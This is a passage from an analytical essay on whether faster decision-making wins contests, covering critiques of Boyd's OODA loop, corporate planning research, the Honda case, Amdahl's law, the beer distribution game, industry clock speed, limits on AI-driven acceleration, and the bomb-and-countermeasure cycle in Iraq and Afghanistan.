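In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Robinson attacks the history behind Boyd's theory. Boyd learned much of what he knew about German methods from the postwar accounts of generals such as Guderian, Manstein and Hermann Balck, who had reputations to protect. Robinson says Boyd also relied on Basil Liddell Hart, a British writer who tried to claim credit for inspiring blitzkrieg. At conferences in 1979 and 1980, Boyd and his allies questioned Balck and another general, Friedrich von Mellenthin, whose answers contradicted many of the group's beliefs. Robinson argues that Boyd ignored or misrepresented these answers when he should have revised his theory.

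Brown replies that Robinson relied mainly on a 1978 recording, made before the conferences. Boyd's papers contain 33 sets of slides for his main briefing, *Patterns of Conflict*, including several from after the conferences, and 44 sets for his later briefings. Around 1986 Boyd told an audience that Liddell Hart's book on strategy was "a lot of garbage". In a 1989 lecture he named Liddell Hart 6 times, the ancient Chinese writer Sun Tzu 37 times and Clausewitz 46 times.

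Brown answers the charge of deceit well. To prove that Boyd misled people, Robinson would have had to compare what Boyd said before and after the interviews, and he didn't. Brown's defense of Boyd's history is weaker. He doesn't identify a passage in which Boyd corrected his account of German methods, and he accepts that the interviews raise "entirely valid questions". Counting names proves little, since people can absorb a writer's ideas and still dislike the writer. Osinga, who admires Boyd, also describes Boyd's military history as heavily biased and says Boyd may have cherry-picked examples.

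Mark Peters, a retired air force officer, reviewed Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* and found it more damaging to Boyd as a historian than as a strategist. But Boyd's history and his strategy are hard to separate, because he offered the German campaigns as evidence that his theory worked. The campaign of 1940 also depended on a good forecast and a lot of luck. Peters also objects, fairly, that Robinson treats manoeuvre and destruction as opposites, when an army can manoeuvre in order to destroy.

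The 2025 edition makes such disputes easier to settle. Recordings of Boyd's lectures had been available since his death, but the sound was so poor that they were hard to listen to. Brown complains that other writers often made claims about Boyd with little or no evidence. Readers can now check those claims against Boyd's words, and compare his words with what Balck had told him. The edition includes a 1989 *Patterns of Conflict* lecture in which Balck comes up on about 20 pages of the transcript.

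The edition also shows that Boyd mentions the loop, his most famous idea, in all the recorded briefings, but Brown found that he never describes it in any significant detail. No recorded lecture accompanies the 1995 diagram, so anyone who explains its arrows has to work from the drawing, a few notes and Boyd's earlier talks.

### From the cockpit to the whole war

A pilot in a dogfight observes, decides and acts alone. The British officer J. P. Storr objected in 2001 that armies don't work like this, because many people at different levels make decisions at the same time. Osinga answers that Boyd knew this, since in *Patterns of Conflict* he gave each level of command its own cycle, with quick cycles at the bottom fitting inside slower and broader ones at the top.

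This answers Storr's objection but creates another difficulty. If an army has many loops, a claim that one side got inside the other's loop means little unless it specifies which loop. German divisions in 1941 usually outpaced the Soviet units opposite them, while the German high command took months to notice that its plan had failed. A historian could use the theory to explain a German victory or a German defeat, depending on the level they picked.

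Cavanaugh, a US Army officer, argues in *The Weakness of OODA* (2021) that winning fights quickly does not add up to winning a war. Cavanaugh notes that autocracies can usually act before democracies do. North Korea can attack whenever it likes, without persuading a parliament, yet it doesn't get whatever it wants. In 1991 the American-led coalition beat the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, but this did not settle the conflict with Iraq. A fast winner may also face a second opponent, or frighten other countries into allying against it, as Napoleon did.

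The North Korean example is a weak test of whether speed helps, since the country is also poor and isolated. But it counts against the boldest claim, that speed alone can win the whole contest. The objection about alliances is stronger against Boyd's followers than against Boyd, who wanted a country's aims to attract the uncommitted and isolate its enemies. Osinga calls Boyd's treatment of this level of strategy somewhat superficial and perhaps naive. Boyd recognised that strategy involves more than tempo, but he said much less about the rest.

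Cavanaugh also complains that the loop prescribes one speed for every problem, faster than the opponent. Boyd's texts don't support this. His tactical advice calls for irregularity as well as quickness, and Osinga points out that a constant fast pace is itself a pattern an opponent can learn. The complaint does apply to how the US military used the idea. *Joint Vision 2010*, a 1996 Joint Chiefs of Staff document, promised that American forces would gain "OODA-loop dominance" by doing everything much more quickly than their opponents. Cavanaugh thinks Boyd is partly to blame for such readings, because he could have written his theory down.

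Boyd said that tempo should vary, but he gave no method for deciding when to slow down. The mathematics of repeated games provides one for the special case in which a player knows how long its opponent's memory lasts. Otherwise the player has to judge when to slow down, and that judgement depends on orientation.

Strategic Studies Quarterly raises a related question from Robinson's book, whether a slower loop with accurate information would beat a faster one with bad information. It sometimes would, since false reports in the two-site model can reduce an attacker's accuracy more than an extra day's delay does. Peters suggests that modern sensors may make loops faster and more accurate. That seems likely for finding an enemy's tanks, but sensors help much less in judging what the enemy's leaders will do next.

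## Planned and emergent strategy in companies, 1965 to 2003

Management scholars have argued about planning for almost as long as Boyd's readers have argued about tempo. Because there are thousands of companies, researchers can compare hundreds of firms that plan with hundreds that don't, or quick deciders with slow ones, whereas historians of war have only a few campaigns to study.

### Ansoff's planning model

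Strategic planning became fashionable after Igor Ansoff published *Corporate Strategy* in 1965. His method begins with a forecast. Suppose a pump maker wants a profit of $20 million in five years, and its planners expect $14 million if it carries on as it is. They look for ways to earn the other $6 million, such as selling more pumps to existing customers, finding new customers, designing new products or entering a new business. They compare these options with the firm's strengths, choose one and turn it into budgets and schedules.

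If the forecast is wrong, the planners are trying to fill a gap of the wrong size. Ansoff knew this, and in 1975 he advised firms to start preparing when they noticed "weak signals" (early, vague signs of change), because a firm that waits for a solid forecast may have too little time to respond.

### Emergent strategy

Henry Mintzberg, a professor at McGill University, became the best-known critic of strategic planning. He recalls in Puyt and Antoniou (2026, *Perspectives in Strategy*) that he had once hoped to build his doctoral thesis on Ansoff's book. Mintzberg (1979) defined a strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions. A strategy is deliberate if people intended the pattern beforehand, and emergent if the pattern arose despite their intentions or without any.

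One of Mintzberg's favourite examples is IKEA's account of how it came to sell furniture in flat packs. A worker could not fit a table into his car, so he took the legs off. Somebody then realised that customers must have the same trouble.

Mintzberg and Waters (1985) treated deliberate and emergent strategy as two ends of a continuum. A strategy could be perfectly deliberate only if everyone shared the same precise intentions and the outside world was predictable, harmless or under the firm's control. A perfectly emergent strategy would need consistent behaviour that nobody intended. Real strategies are mixtures, and the paper describes eight types, ranging roughly from the most deliberate to the most emergent.

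| Type | How the pattern arises |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders set precise aims and enforce them through budgets and controls |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader follows a personal vision and can change it at will |
| Ideological | Members share a vision and pursue it together |
| Umbrella | Leaders set broad limits and others choose within them |
| Process | Leaders control hiring and procedures and leave the content to others |
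| Unconnected | One unit goes its own way, whatever the rest of the organisation does |
| Consensus | People adjust to one another until a common pattern forms |
| Imposed | Outside forces leave the organisation little choice |

The umbrella type is close to mission command, but none of the eight types requires speed. A firm with an emergent strategy relies on learning instead of prediction, but it may learn slowly and still do well if its rivals are slower or its customers are patient.

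### Two accounts of Honda in America

The argument about emergent strategy has long centred on how Honda came to dominate the American motorcycle market. The first influential account was *Strategy alternatives for the British motorcycle industry* (1975), a report by the Boston Consulting Group, which the British government had hired to advise on Britain's failing motorcycle makers. The report attributed the success of Honda and other Japanese firms to high volume and low costs. These firms had made small motorcycles in huge numbers at home, which lowered their costs, and then used low prices to win sales abroad, which lowered their costs further.

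The consultants relied on the experience curve, a rule that the cost of making each unit falls by a fixed percentage whenever a firm's total past output doubles. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, a firm that has made ten times as many motorcycles as its rival can make each one for about 48% of the rival's cost. The rival cannot easily close the gap by copying the leader, because the leader's output is growing too.

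The consultants offered the British makers three strategies. According to Classic Bike Hub's *Boston Consulting Group's Report*, one was to make only 15,000 to 20,000 motorcycles a year and sell them for 30 to 40% more than Japanese machines. The consultants' report led the government to refuse further aid to Norton Villiers Triumph, the main surviving British maker.

Business schools taught the Honda case as an example of brilliant strategy. In 1984 Richard Pascale, an American management scholar, published a very different account, based on interviews with the managers who had opened Honda's US business. They had arrived in 1959 hoping to sell larger motorcycles. Americans rode these farther and faster than the Japanese did, and the motorcycles began to leak oil and wear out their clutches. Meanwhile the managers were running errands around Los Angeles on Honda's 50cc Super Cub. People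 noticed the small bikes, and a buyer from the Sears department store chain telephoned. The managers held back at first because they feared that small bikes would put off serious motorcyclists. They began selling the Super Cub after the larger motorcycles failed, because they had little else to sell.

Honda also underestimated how fast American demand would grow. It expected growth of 5% a year, which would have roughly doubled the market by 1975, but the market grew about ninefold, according to figures in Yu's *The Revolutionary Approach Honda Took to Rise Above Competition*. Pascale credited senior managers who were "humble enough not to take their initial strategic positions too seriously".

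Pascale's story also has weaknesses, because the managers were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier and knew how well things had turned out. Michael Goold, who had worked on the consultants' report, objected that it was meant to advise the British on what to do next, not to write Honda's history. Mintzberg answered that a wrong account of how Honda developed its strategy would mislead any manager who tried to learn from it.

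The economist John Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, lists other explanations for that success. Gary Hamel and C.K. Prahalad, for example, attributed it to Honda's "core competence" in making engines. Mair, in *Learning from Japan?*, critically reviews how strategy theorists have used Honda. If one case fits so many theories, it is weak evidence for any of them. Kay concludes that there is no true story and no point in debating what it might be.

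That goes too far, because the two accounts can both be right about different things. Low costs help explain why the British could not win back the market, and Pascale's interviews help explain why Honda entered it with a small motorcycle. The managers predicted badly and recovered by paying attention, but only because Honda already had a cheap, reliable small motorcycle designed for Japan. Learning quickly that customers wanted one would have been much less useful if the engineers had then needed several years to develop it.

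Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron (2016) return to the dispute in *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda*, asking whether decisions made in the United States matched what upper management had intended. Their title suggests that the managers may have followed precedent instead. People who repeat what worked at home don't need to forecast the new market or experiment in it.

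### What Mintzberg and Ansoff conceded

In *The design school*, Mintzberg (1990) attacked the idea that a chief executive should consciously design a strategy that matches the firm's strengths to its opportunities, then leave others to carry it out. He thought this separated thinking from acting, so nobody could change the strategy in response to what the firm learned along the way. But he accepted that the approach could work if one person could grasp all the relevant facts and the situation stayed stable or predictable for long enough.

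Ansoff replied in 1991 that he had belonged for 40 years to one of the schools Mintzberg was trying to discredit, and that his 1965 book had come from practical experience. He also argued that learning by trial and error is expensive and slow, so a firm that waits for a pattern to emerge in a fast-changing market may miss its opportunity. He accepted that trial and error works when the market changes in small steps and more slowly than the firm can respond. Mintzberg titled his answer *Learning 1, Planning 0*.

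Each man therefore accepted the other's method in calm markets and recommended his own for turbulent ones. Turbulence makes forecasts less accurate, as Mintzberg argued, but it also shortens the time that an experiment's results stay useful.

Mintzberg later gave planners a larger role. In *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II*, he argues that no technique can create a strategy, but that planners can work out the consequences of one that managers have already created. Other scholars did not accept this division of labour. In *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*, Mintzberg quotes a 2007 interview in which Michael Porter of Harvard Business School said he "completely" rejected the premise of Mintzberg's argument. Puyt and Antoniou consider the debate unsettled and think most organisations need both planning and learning.

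### Eight computer companies

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) gives the most detailed evidence that a company can do without forecasts. Kathleen Eisenhardt studied eight American microcomputer makers in 1984 and 1985, when IBM had recently entered the market and technology was changing quickly. Her team interviewed every top manager at each firm and reconstructed one or two major decisions, asking for dates and events more than opinions. She timed each decision from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act, so her measure leaves out the part of the decision cycle in which the firm carried the decision out.

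| Firm (pseudonym) | Months to decide | Options considered | Sales, 1983 to 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4 and 2 | Up | Sales up 50%, broke even |
| Forefront | 2 | 3 | Up | First public share offering |
| Zap | 3 | 4 | Up | Sales up 50%, first public share offering |
| Promise | 4 | 3 | Up | Sales up 500%, smaller losses |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | 2 and 2 | Flat | New chief executive, sales up 50%, profitable |
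| Neutron | 12 | 2 | Flat | Bankrupt |
| Alpha | 12 | 2 | Down | Sales down 1%, small profit |
| Presidential | 18 | 2 | Flat | Sales down 30%, still losing money |

Eisenhardt found that fast deciders gathered more information and considered more options than slow ones, the opposite of what earlier researchers had expected. The fast teams followed current figures on orders, cash, stock and competitors, and Zap's managers checked new orders every day. Omicron's managers spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. They took a year to decide that they needed a new strategy and another six months to choose one. Triumph's managers made both decisions in six weeks, while also choosing a new product, scheduling three product releases and redoing the firm's budget.

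The fast teams also compared their options at the same time instead of one after another. When Zap needed money, its managers negotiated with several possible partners while exploring bank loans, venture capital and a share offering. After their preferred partner walked away, they quickly signed with their second choice. They had prepared for any of the deals to fail, so they did not have to predict which one would. Presidential's managers spent nine months on one option and, when it collapsed, another five months finding a replacement.

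Fast deciders still used some foresight. Zap's managers began looking for money because their computer model predicted that cash would run short. Like Moltke's railway timetables, this was a forecast about their own side. Triumph's managers planned for the worst outcome of each major decision. Every fast team also had an experienced adviser, and Zap's two were 10 to 20 years older than most of their colleagues. The advisers' experience probably substituted in part for the forecasts used elsewhere.

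Eisenhardt called her evidence that speed improves performance "tenuous". Sales were already rising at all four fast firms in 1984 and at none of the slow ones, so success may have made quick agreement easier. Omicron's recovery is harder to explain this way because it followed the arrival of a chief executive who decided faster, though he also changed other things. Promise's huge growth started from sales of only about $1 million. Eisenhardt's conclusions came from the same eight firms that illustrate them, so they still needed testing on other companies.

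### Larger samples

Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that faster strategic decisions predicted higher growth and profit later on. Measuring performance afterwards makes it less likely that success caused the speed. But good management might explain both the fast decisions and the growth. The study also relied on performance figures from the chief executives themselves.

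Shepherd (2020) described research on the speed of strategic decisions as sparse and its results as conflicting. It was still unclear whether speed makes the decisions themselves better or worse.

Researchers have studied planning far more than speed. *Strategic-Planning and Firm Performance* (Miller and Cardinal, 1994) combined the results of 26 studies and concluded that planning improves performance. It attributed most of the disagreement between earlier studies to differences in method. *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1991), by the management scholar Brian Boyd (not John Boyd), had combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations and found only modest correlations between planning and performance. A correlation of 0.2, for example, would mean that planning accounts statistically for 4% of the variation in performance.

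More recent analyses also find a positive link between planning and performance. George, Walker and Monster, in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. They found that planning does more to help organisations reach their goals than to make them efficient. Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2023), in *Meta‐analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, used 183 samples. According to TU Dresden's summary, *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), they found that the link has been stable over time and is stronger for manufacturers than for other firms.

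The university presents this as a clear answer to managers who doubt that planning still works in turbulent times, but a link that has stayed stable over the years could still be weaker in turbulent industries than in calm ones. Peter Brews and Michelle Hunt tested that possibility more directly in 1999, using data on the planning practices of 656 firms. They found that good planning combined formal plans with gradual adjustment, especially in unstable environments. Instability did not make planning less useful, and firms in unstable environments planned better and changed their plans more readily.

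Brews and Hunt found that firms still benefit from planning when conditions are unstable, as Ansoff argued, but that they need to keep changing the plan, as Mintzberg argued. Moltke had run the campaign of 1870 in much the same way, planning ahead and revising as it went on.

### Missing failures and reversed causes

All these studies have trouble accounting for companies that no longer exist. For example, 100 careful firms might each earn a 10% return, while half of 100 hasty firms earn 30% and the other half lose everything. A researcher who surveys only the survivors will find that the hasty firms earned three times as much as the careful ones. With the failures included, the hasty firms lost 35% on average. Eisenhardt's sample has this problem because all eight firms were still in business when she studied them. If snap decisions had already ruined other firms, those firms could not have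 appeared in her sample.

Brews and Hunt found that formal planning was linked to outside measures of performance only after at least four years. Firms may need that long to learn to plan well, but firms in trouble may also abandon their planning departments after a year or two, which would leave mostly healthy firms among the long-term planners. In *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994) addressed part of this problem by following large American manufacturers for longer and examining which survived. They still found that planning had a small positive effect.

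Cause and effect can also run the other way, because profitable firms can afford planners and firms with plenty of cash can risk quick decisions. Analysts may encourage the same pattern. The University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business reports a study of how they respond when new chief executives announce their strategies. Analysts preferred speed at healthy firms with a chief executive from inside the company, but saw moving too fast as a risk at troubled firms. If chief executives respond to these preferences, fast deciders will tend to work at firms that were already doing well.

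### Honda against Yamaha

Kay notes that the Boston Consulting Group later drew a new lesson from Honda's success, which it called time-based competition. George Stalk, one of its consultants, argued for the idea in 1988 using a different episode from Honda's history. In the early 1980s, Yamaha set out to overtake Honda as the world's largest motorcycle maker. Each company had about 60 models. Over the next 18 months, Honda introduced or replaced 113 models, while Yamaha made 37 changes. Honda's newer models made Yamaha's look old, unsold Yamahas filled dealers' showrooms, and Yamaha's president publicly conceded defeat.

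Honda's quick release of new models is the closest business parallel to Boyd's argument that the faster side can make its opponent's responses obsolete. Stalk thought Honda could release them quickly because of how it had organised design and manufacturing. If so, its advantage lay in the whole cycle, from noticing what customers wanted to putting a motorcycle in the shop.

The model counts can't show how much of Honda's victory came from speed. Honda, the larger company, also cut prices, advertised heavily and filled dealers' shops with stock. A slower Honda might still have won a price war. Stalk also chose a case that suited the theory he was promoting, and he did not count the companies that launched dozens of new models and went bankrupt.

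### How a market differs from a war

Honda and Yamaha were unusual in fighting each other so directly. Most firms succeed or fail because of customers, who rarely try to mislead sellers about what they want. Quick feedback is therefore more valuable in a market than in a war. Zap's managers could learn a lot from each day's orders, whereas an army's reports often come from an enemy trying to deceive it.

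The market can also grow, so one firm's gain need not be another's loss. Many of Honda's early American customers had never owned a motorcycle, so Honda did not have to take them from a competitor. A slow firm can also look for customers its faster rivals ignore, as the consultants suggested to the British, whereas an enemy may pursue a slow army that retreats to a quiet province.

Mistakes are also usually easier to survive in business than in war. The law limits what shareholders can lose and forbids a company to cut its rival's telephone cables. Investors can back ten fast-moving firms and make money even if seven fail, but a country with only one army cannot spread its risk this way. When Neutron went bankrupt, its engineers could look for work elsewhere. Yamaha lost decisively to Honda but still makes motorcycles.

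## How the pace of the environment limits the value of fast decisions

Eisenhardt measured how long computer companies took to decide, up to the point when they committed themselves to act. In most contests, much of the delay comes after that point, while people build, ship or march, and deciding faster doesn't shorten it. Deciding faster also doesn't shorten the delay before a decision, while people find out what has happened.

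### Amdahl's law

Suppose an army takes 8 days to confirm that its enemy has switched to a new supply route, 6 days to decide what to do and 16 days to get troops there. The response takes 30 days. Even a machine that decided instantly would only cut this to 24 days, making the response 1.25 times as fast, because confirming the switch and moving the troops would take as long as before.

Computer designers call this limit Amdahl's law. In the 1960s many engineers hoped to build faster computers by running many processors at once. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, which apparently had to happen in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share in special cases but doubted they could cut it to a third of its size. Extra processors could therefore make a computer at most five to seven times faster.

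Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the formula that others drew from it is short. If deciding takes up a share f of the cycle and becomes k times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

| Share of the cycle spent deciding | Gain if deciding is 10 times faster | Gain if deciding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
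| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The value of a fast decision therefore depends mostly on how long everything else takes. General Lafontaine's counterattack at Sedan took twelve and a half hours, and nine or ten of them passed before he gave the order. An instant order would have made his response roughly four times as fast.

A small gain in speed can still matter if it lets a side act just before its opponent changes course. If the enemy changes its supply route every 28 days, cutting the response from 30 days to 24 gives the troops four days to do damage. If the enemy changes route every 20 days, 24 days is still too slow, and only foresight would help. An army that predicted the new route 16 days ahead could have troops waiting there on the first day.

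Learning takes longer than responding, because the army also has to see whether its response worked. If it needs another 30 days to find out whether blocking the road has hurt the enemy, the full loop takes 60 days, and deciding instantly would make the loop only 1.11 times as fast. Deciding more often than results come back doesn't improve a learner's guarantee, as the theorems on delayed feedback showed, and in some systems it does real damage.

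### Acting before the results are in

For example, a reservoir might be 10 cm too low, with a gauge that shows the level from two hours ago. At each reading, the operator immediately adds or removes enough water to correct the level shown. An operator who does this every three hours adds 10 cm, sees at the next reading that the level is right, and stops.

An operator who acts every hour adds 10 cm three times before the gauge shows any change, which leaves the water 20 cm too high. The corrections then get larger, and after seven hours the water is 40 cm too low. An operator who acts every six minutes adds 10 cm twenty-one times in the first two hours, which leaves the water two metres too high.

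The operator can act often without doing this in two ways. The first is to make smaller corrections. Correcting a fifth of the reading each hour brings the level to within half a centimetre after six corrections. The second is to record the water added since the reading and subtract it, which makes acting every six minutes harmless. This second method requires a modest forecast of what the operator's past actions are about to do.

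The beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students about delays, tests whether people make that forecast. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, analysed how people play it. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player fills incoming orders and decides how much to order from the next player up the chain. The beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case ordered but not yet supplied costs $1.00, and the team tries to keep its total cost low. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

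Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 on, but the players' orders still swing widely. In Sterman's games, weekly orders peaked on average at 15 cases for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories. Supply chain researchers call this growth in the swings from retailer to factory the bullwhip effect. Players first ran out of beer, then ordered far more than they could sell.

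Sterman had records of 48 games and kept the 11 with accurate bookkeeping, which had 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. The average team's costs were $2,028, compared with $204 for a computer that followed a simple ordering rule and had no more information than the players. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Sterman chose the rule's settings by finding which worked best in this same game. However, teams in the discarded games tended to do slightly worse, so his sample makes the players look slightly better than they were.

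The players made the mistake of forgetting beer they had already ordered, and Sterman estimated that the average player took only about a third of it into account. He compares this to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come yet. One factory's player ignored outstanding orders altogether and each week ordered about two-thirds of the apparent shortfall. Orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. Another factory received even more erratic orders from its distributor, but the factory's player counted all its outstanding orders, and the swings became smaller there instead of larger.

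Under the best settings for Sterman's rule, each player ordered enough every week to cover the whole shortfall, after counting all the beer already on its way, so quick correction was not in itself the problem.

After the game, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought, they typically drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and many thought they could have done better with a good demand forecast. Sterman argued that even a perfect forecast would not stop a manager who forgets past orders from ordering too much. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) found evidence for his argument. They told every player in advance how demand would vary, and the bullwhip effect still appeared.

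Fast information and logistics don't abolish business cycles or the bullwhip effect either, as Fine (2010) argues in *Value Chain Dynamics*, a set of lecture slides. His example is Cisco, a maker of network equipment that had invested early in internet links with its suppliers. Yet in April 2001 its chief executive, John Chambers, was describing "a 100-year flood".

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a language model in each of the game's four roles and compared the results with those of more than 100 students. Without any special preparation, the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% below the students'. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% below the students', while older models did worse than the students. The models waited just as long for their beer, so their savings came from better decisions rather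 than faster ones.

The models were also erratic. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 over 30 identical games but reached 8,644 in the worst. Small differences in early orders changed the amount of beer in stock and in transit, which changed later orders, so the variation grew from week to week and from the retailer to the factory. A fast machine has time to consider each order repeatedly, but sampling 10 or 100 answers and taking the most common didn't make the orders steadier. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound rule for managing stock, so asking again mostly repeated the same errors. A fixed budget, which prevented huge orders, cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%.

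### Clock speed

An environment's clock speed is how quickly it changes and returns the results of actions. The term comes from Charles Fine of MIT, who applied it to industries and wrote the 1998 book *Clockspeed* about it. *Industry Clockspeed and Competency Chain Design* (Fine, 1996) proposed measuring it by how often an industry replaces its products, equipment and ways of organising work. Fine compared electronics and entertainment to fruit flies, which biologists study because their generations are short.

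The personal computer business was among the fastest industries. According to *Beating the Clock*, an article on how firms coped with its pace, a model lasted only about three months by 1999. Michael Dell said the cost of materials was falling by 50% a year, so a part lost nearly 6% of its value for each month in a warehouse. Saving a week was worth much more to a computer maker than it would be to a mining company. Fine ranks mineral extraction among the slowest industries, behind aircraft, cars and microchips.

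In the table below, the figures for the other industries come from Fine and describe the 1990s. The last column is based on the assumption that managers take three weeks over each decision to launch a product or build a plant.

| Industry | Measure | Time | Three weeks as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Life of a model | 3 months | 23% |
| Animated films | Time between major Disney releases | 1 year | 6% |
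| Microchips | Useful life of an Intel plant | 4 years | 1.4% |
| Airliners | Time between major Boeing launches | Just over 5 years | 1.1% |
| Cars | Useful life of a Ford plant | 20 years or more | 0.3% or less |

Instant decisions would be a large advantage in the fastest of these industries and almost unnoticeable in the slowest. Bad decisions also last longer in the slow industries. Intel can correct a mistake when it builds its next plant in four years, while Ford may be left with the wrong plant for twenty.

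Computer networks are much faster than anything in the table. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, so a message can cross the Atlantic and return in less than a tenth of a second. If a person takes ten minutes to answer an alarm and the rest of the response takes one second, replacing the person with a program that decides instantly makes the response about 600 times as fast. Drones change more slowly, and their software can change faster than their hardware. Their makers can load and test new software the same day, but they have to get new motors from a supplier.

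Arms production and construction depend on physical steps that faster thinking barely shortens. Engineers usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. A factory may need more machine tools before it can make more shells, and toolmakers are at the far end of the supply chain, where orders fluctuate most. Fine's slides show that American machine tool orders fluctuated far more than car production between 1961 and 1991.

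Legislation is slow for a different reason, which is that legislators have to bargain with one another. The European Commission proposed the EU's main data protection law in January 2012. Governments and parliament adopted it in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018. Most of that time was spent deciding, but even if a machine had worked out the best text in a second, the legislators would still have had to agree to it. Treating the more than four years before adoption as time a machine could save would therefore make the gain from Amdahl's formula look too large.

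One system can also contain several clock speeds. According to Fine, a car's electronics change quickly, its body more slowly and its engine most slowly. These speeds can change too. Fine noted that circuit boards developed slowly until a new way of mounting components set off a burst of improvement.

### Whether AI would have to wait

People who expect AI to change the world quickly often assume that the rest of the cycle will speed up along with the thinking. As Williams (2026) summarises their view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better ones, these better systems will far surpass people at almost every mental task, and the world will change very soon afterwards, perhaps with a century of technical progress in ten years.

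In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation.

Software development offers some evidence for their position. Narayanan noted in 2026 that AI wrote nearly all the code at many companies, but they released software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off. Amdahl's law predicts something like this. If writing code used to take a third of the time between an idea and a working product, doing it instantly makes the whole process 1.5 times as fast.

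Narayanan expects people to keep work that is hard to specify as a task, so humans would remain a bottleneck however good models become. Models that could also do this work would undermine this forecast. He thinks the bottleneck helps people keep control of AI, and warns that AI improving itself in a closed loop could remove it.

A bottleneck can also be temporary. Amdahl conceded that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another, although it was always hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. Kapoor and colleagues likewise start from the slowness of drug trials and examine the obstacles to testing drugs by computer simulation.

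Replacing half of a six-year programme of trials with simulation would save three years, much more than faster analysis could. But a simulation can replace a trial only if its makers already understand what they are simulating. A new drug is harder to understand than an aircraft wing, and an enemy government is harder still. A simulation of an enemy government would itself be a forecast of how it behaves.

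Running many trials at once can also shorten the wait. Suppose a machine has 64 possible settings, and a month-long test shows which half of the remaining settings contains the best one. Six tests in a row find it in six months, while testing all 64 settings in parallel takes one month. The faster method needs more than ten times as many tests, so it suits a side with plenty of equipment.

Computer scientists had a similar argument. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported that three programs ran more than 1,000 times as fast on 1,024 processors, when Amdahl's formula gave a limit of about 110 to 200 times. His team had given the larger machine larger problems, as users normally do, whereas Amdahl had assumed that the problem stayed the same size.

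Gustafson's answer works for experiments if the aim is to learn more in the same time. A laboratory with a thousand test benches can try a thousand alloys in a month, but if the alloys take a month to corrode, it still has to wait a month for the first result. Trials on an opponent are harder to run side by side. A shop chain can test ten prices in ten towns, but an army that tries ten strategies on one enemy at once won't know which of them the enemy is reacting to.

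A fast actor could also avoid slow domains. An AI that gains little from instant decisions about bridges could concentrate on computer networks or financial trading, where deciding takes up most of the cycle. Fine makes the related claim that companies forced to run at the fastest clock speed are the most likely to stay ahead. Avoiding slow domains seems to deserve more weight than the other replies, because it requires no change in how long anything takes.

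Speed in a fast domain helps in a slow one only if success in the first affects the second. According to the same slides, "the faster the clockspeed, the shorter the reign", so a lead in a fast domain may vanish before it has any effect elsewhere. Money can make the advantage last. For example, profits from a few weeks of trading could buy a factory that took years to build. But if the contest requires more factories than exist, the buyer still has to wait for new ones to be built.

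## Insurgents and large armies in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

The United States and its allies overthrew the governments of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, each within a few months, and then fought insurgents in both countries for years. The insurgents' main weapon was the roadside bomb, which they could redesign much faster than an army could buy new vehicles. In *How the IED Won*, Shell (2017), who disposed of bombs in both countries for the US Navy, attributes about 60% of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan to roadside bombs, more than 3,500 deaths in all.

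### Bombs and countermeasures

By early 2006, insurgents in some parts of Iraq were setting off 70% of their bombs by radio, according to newspaper extracts in Small Wars Journal. The Americans bought jammers to block the signals. The Center for Public Integrity's *JIEDDO the Manhattan Project that bombed* reports that they had 47,000 by 2008, at a cost of more than $3 billion. Insurgents switched to other triggers that cost about as much as the radio ones.

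*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) describes several similar exchanges in Afghanistan. Between 2006 and 2007, coalition troops put rollers in front of their vehicles to set off bombs early, and insurgents changed the bombs so that the rollers no longer protected the vehicles. Troops later received large numbers of metal detectors, the Taliban made bombs that the detectors missed, and the coalition brought in radar in 2010. Insurgents also built stronger bombs in response to stronger armour.

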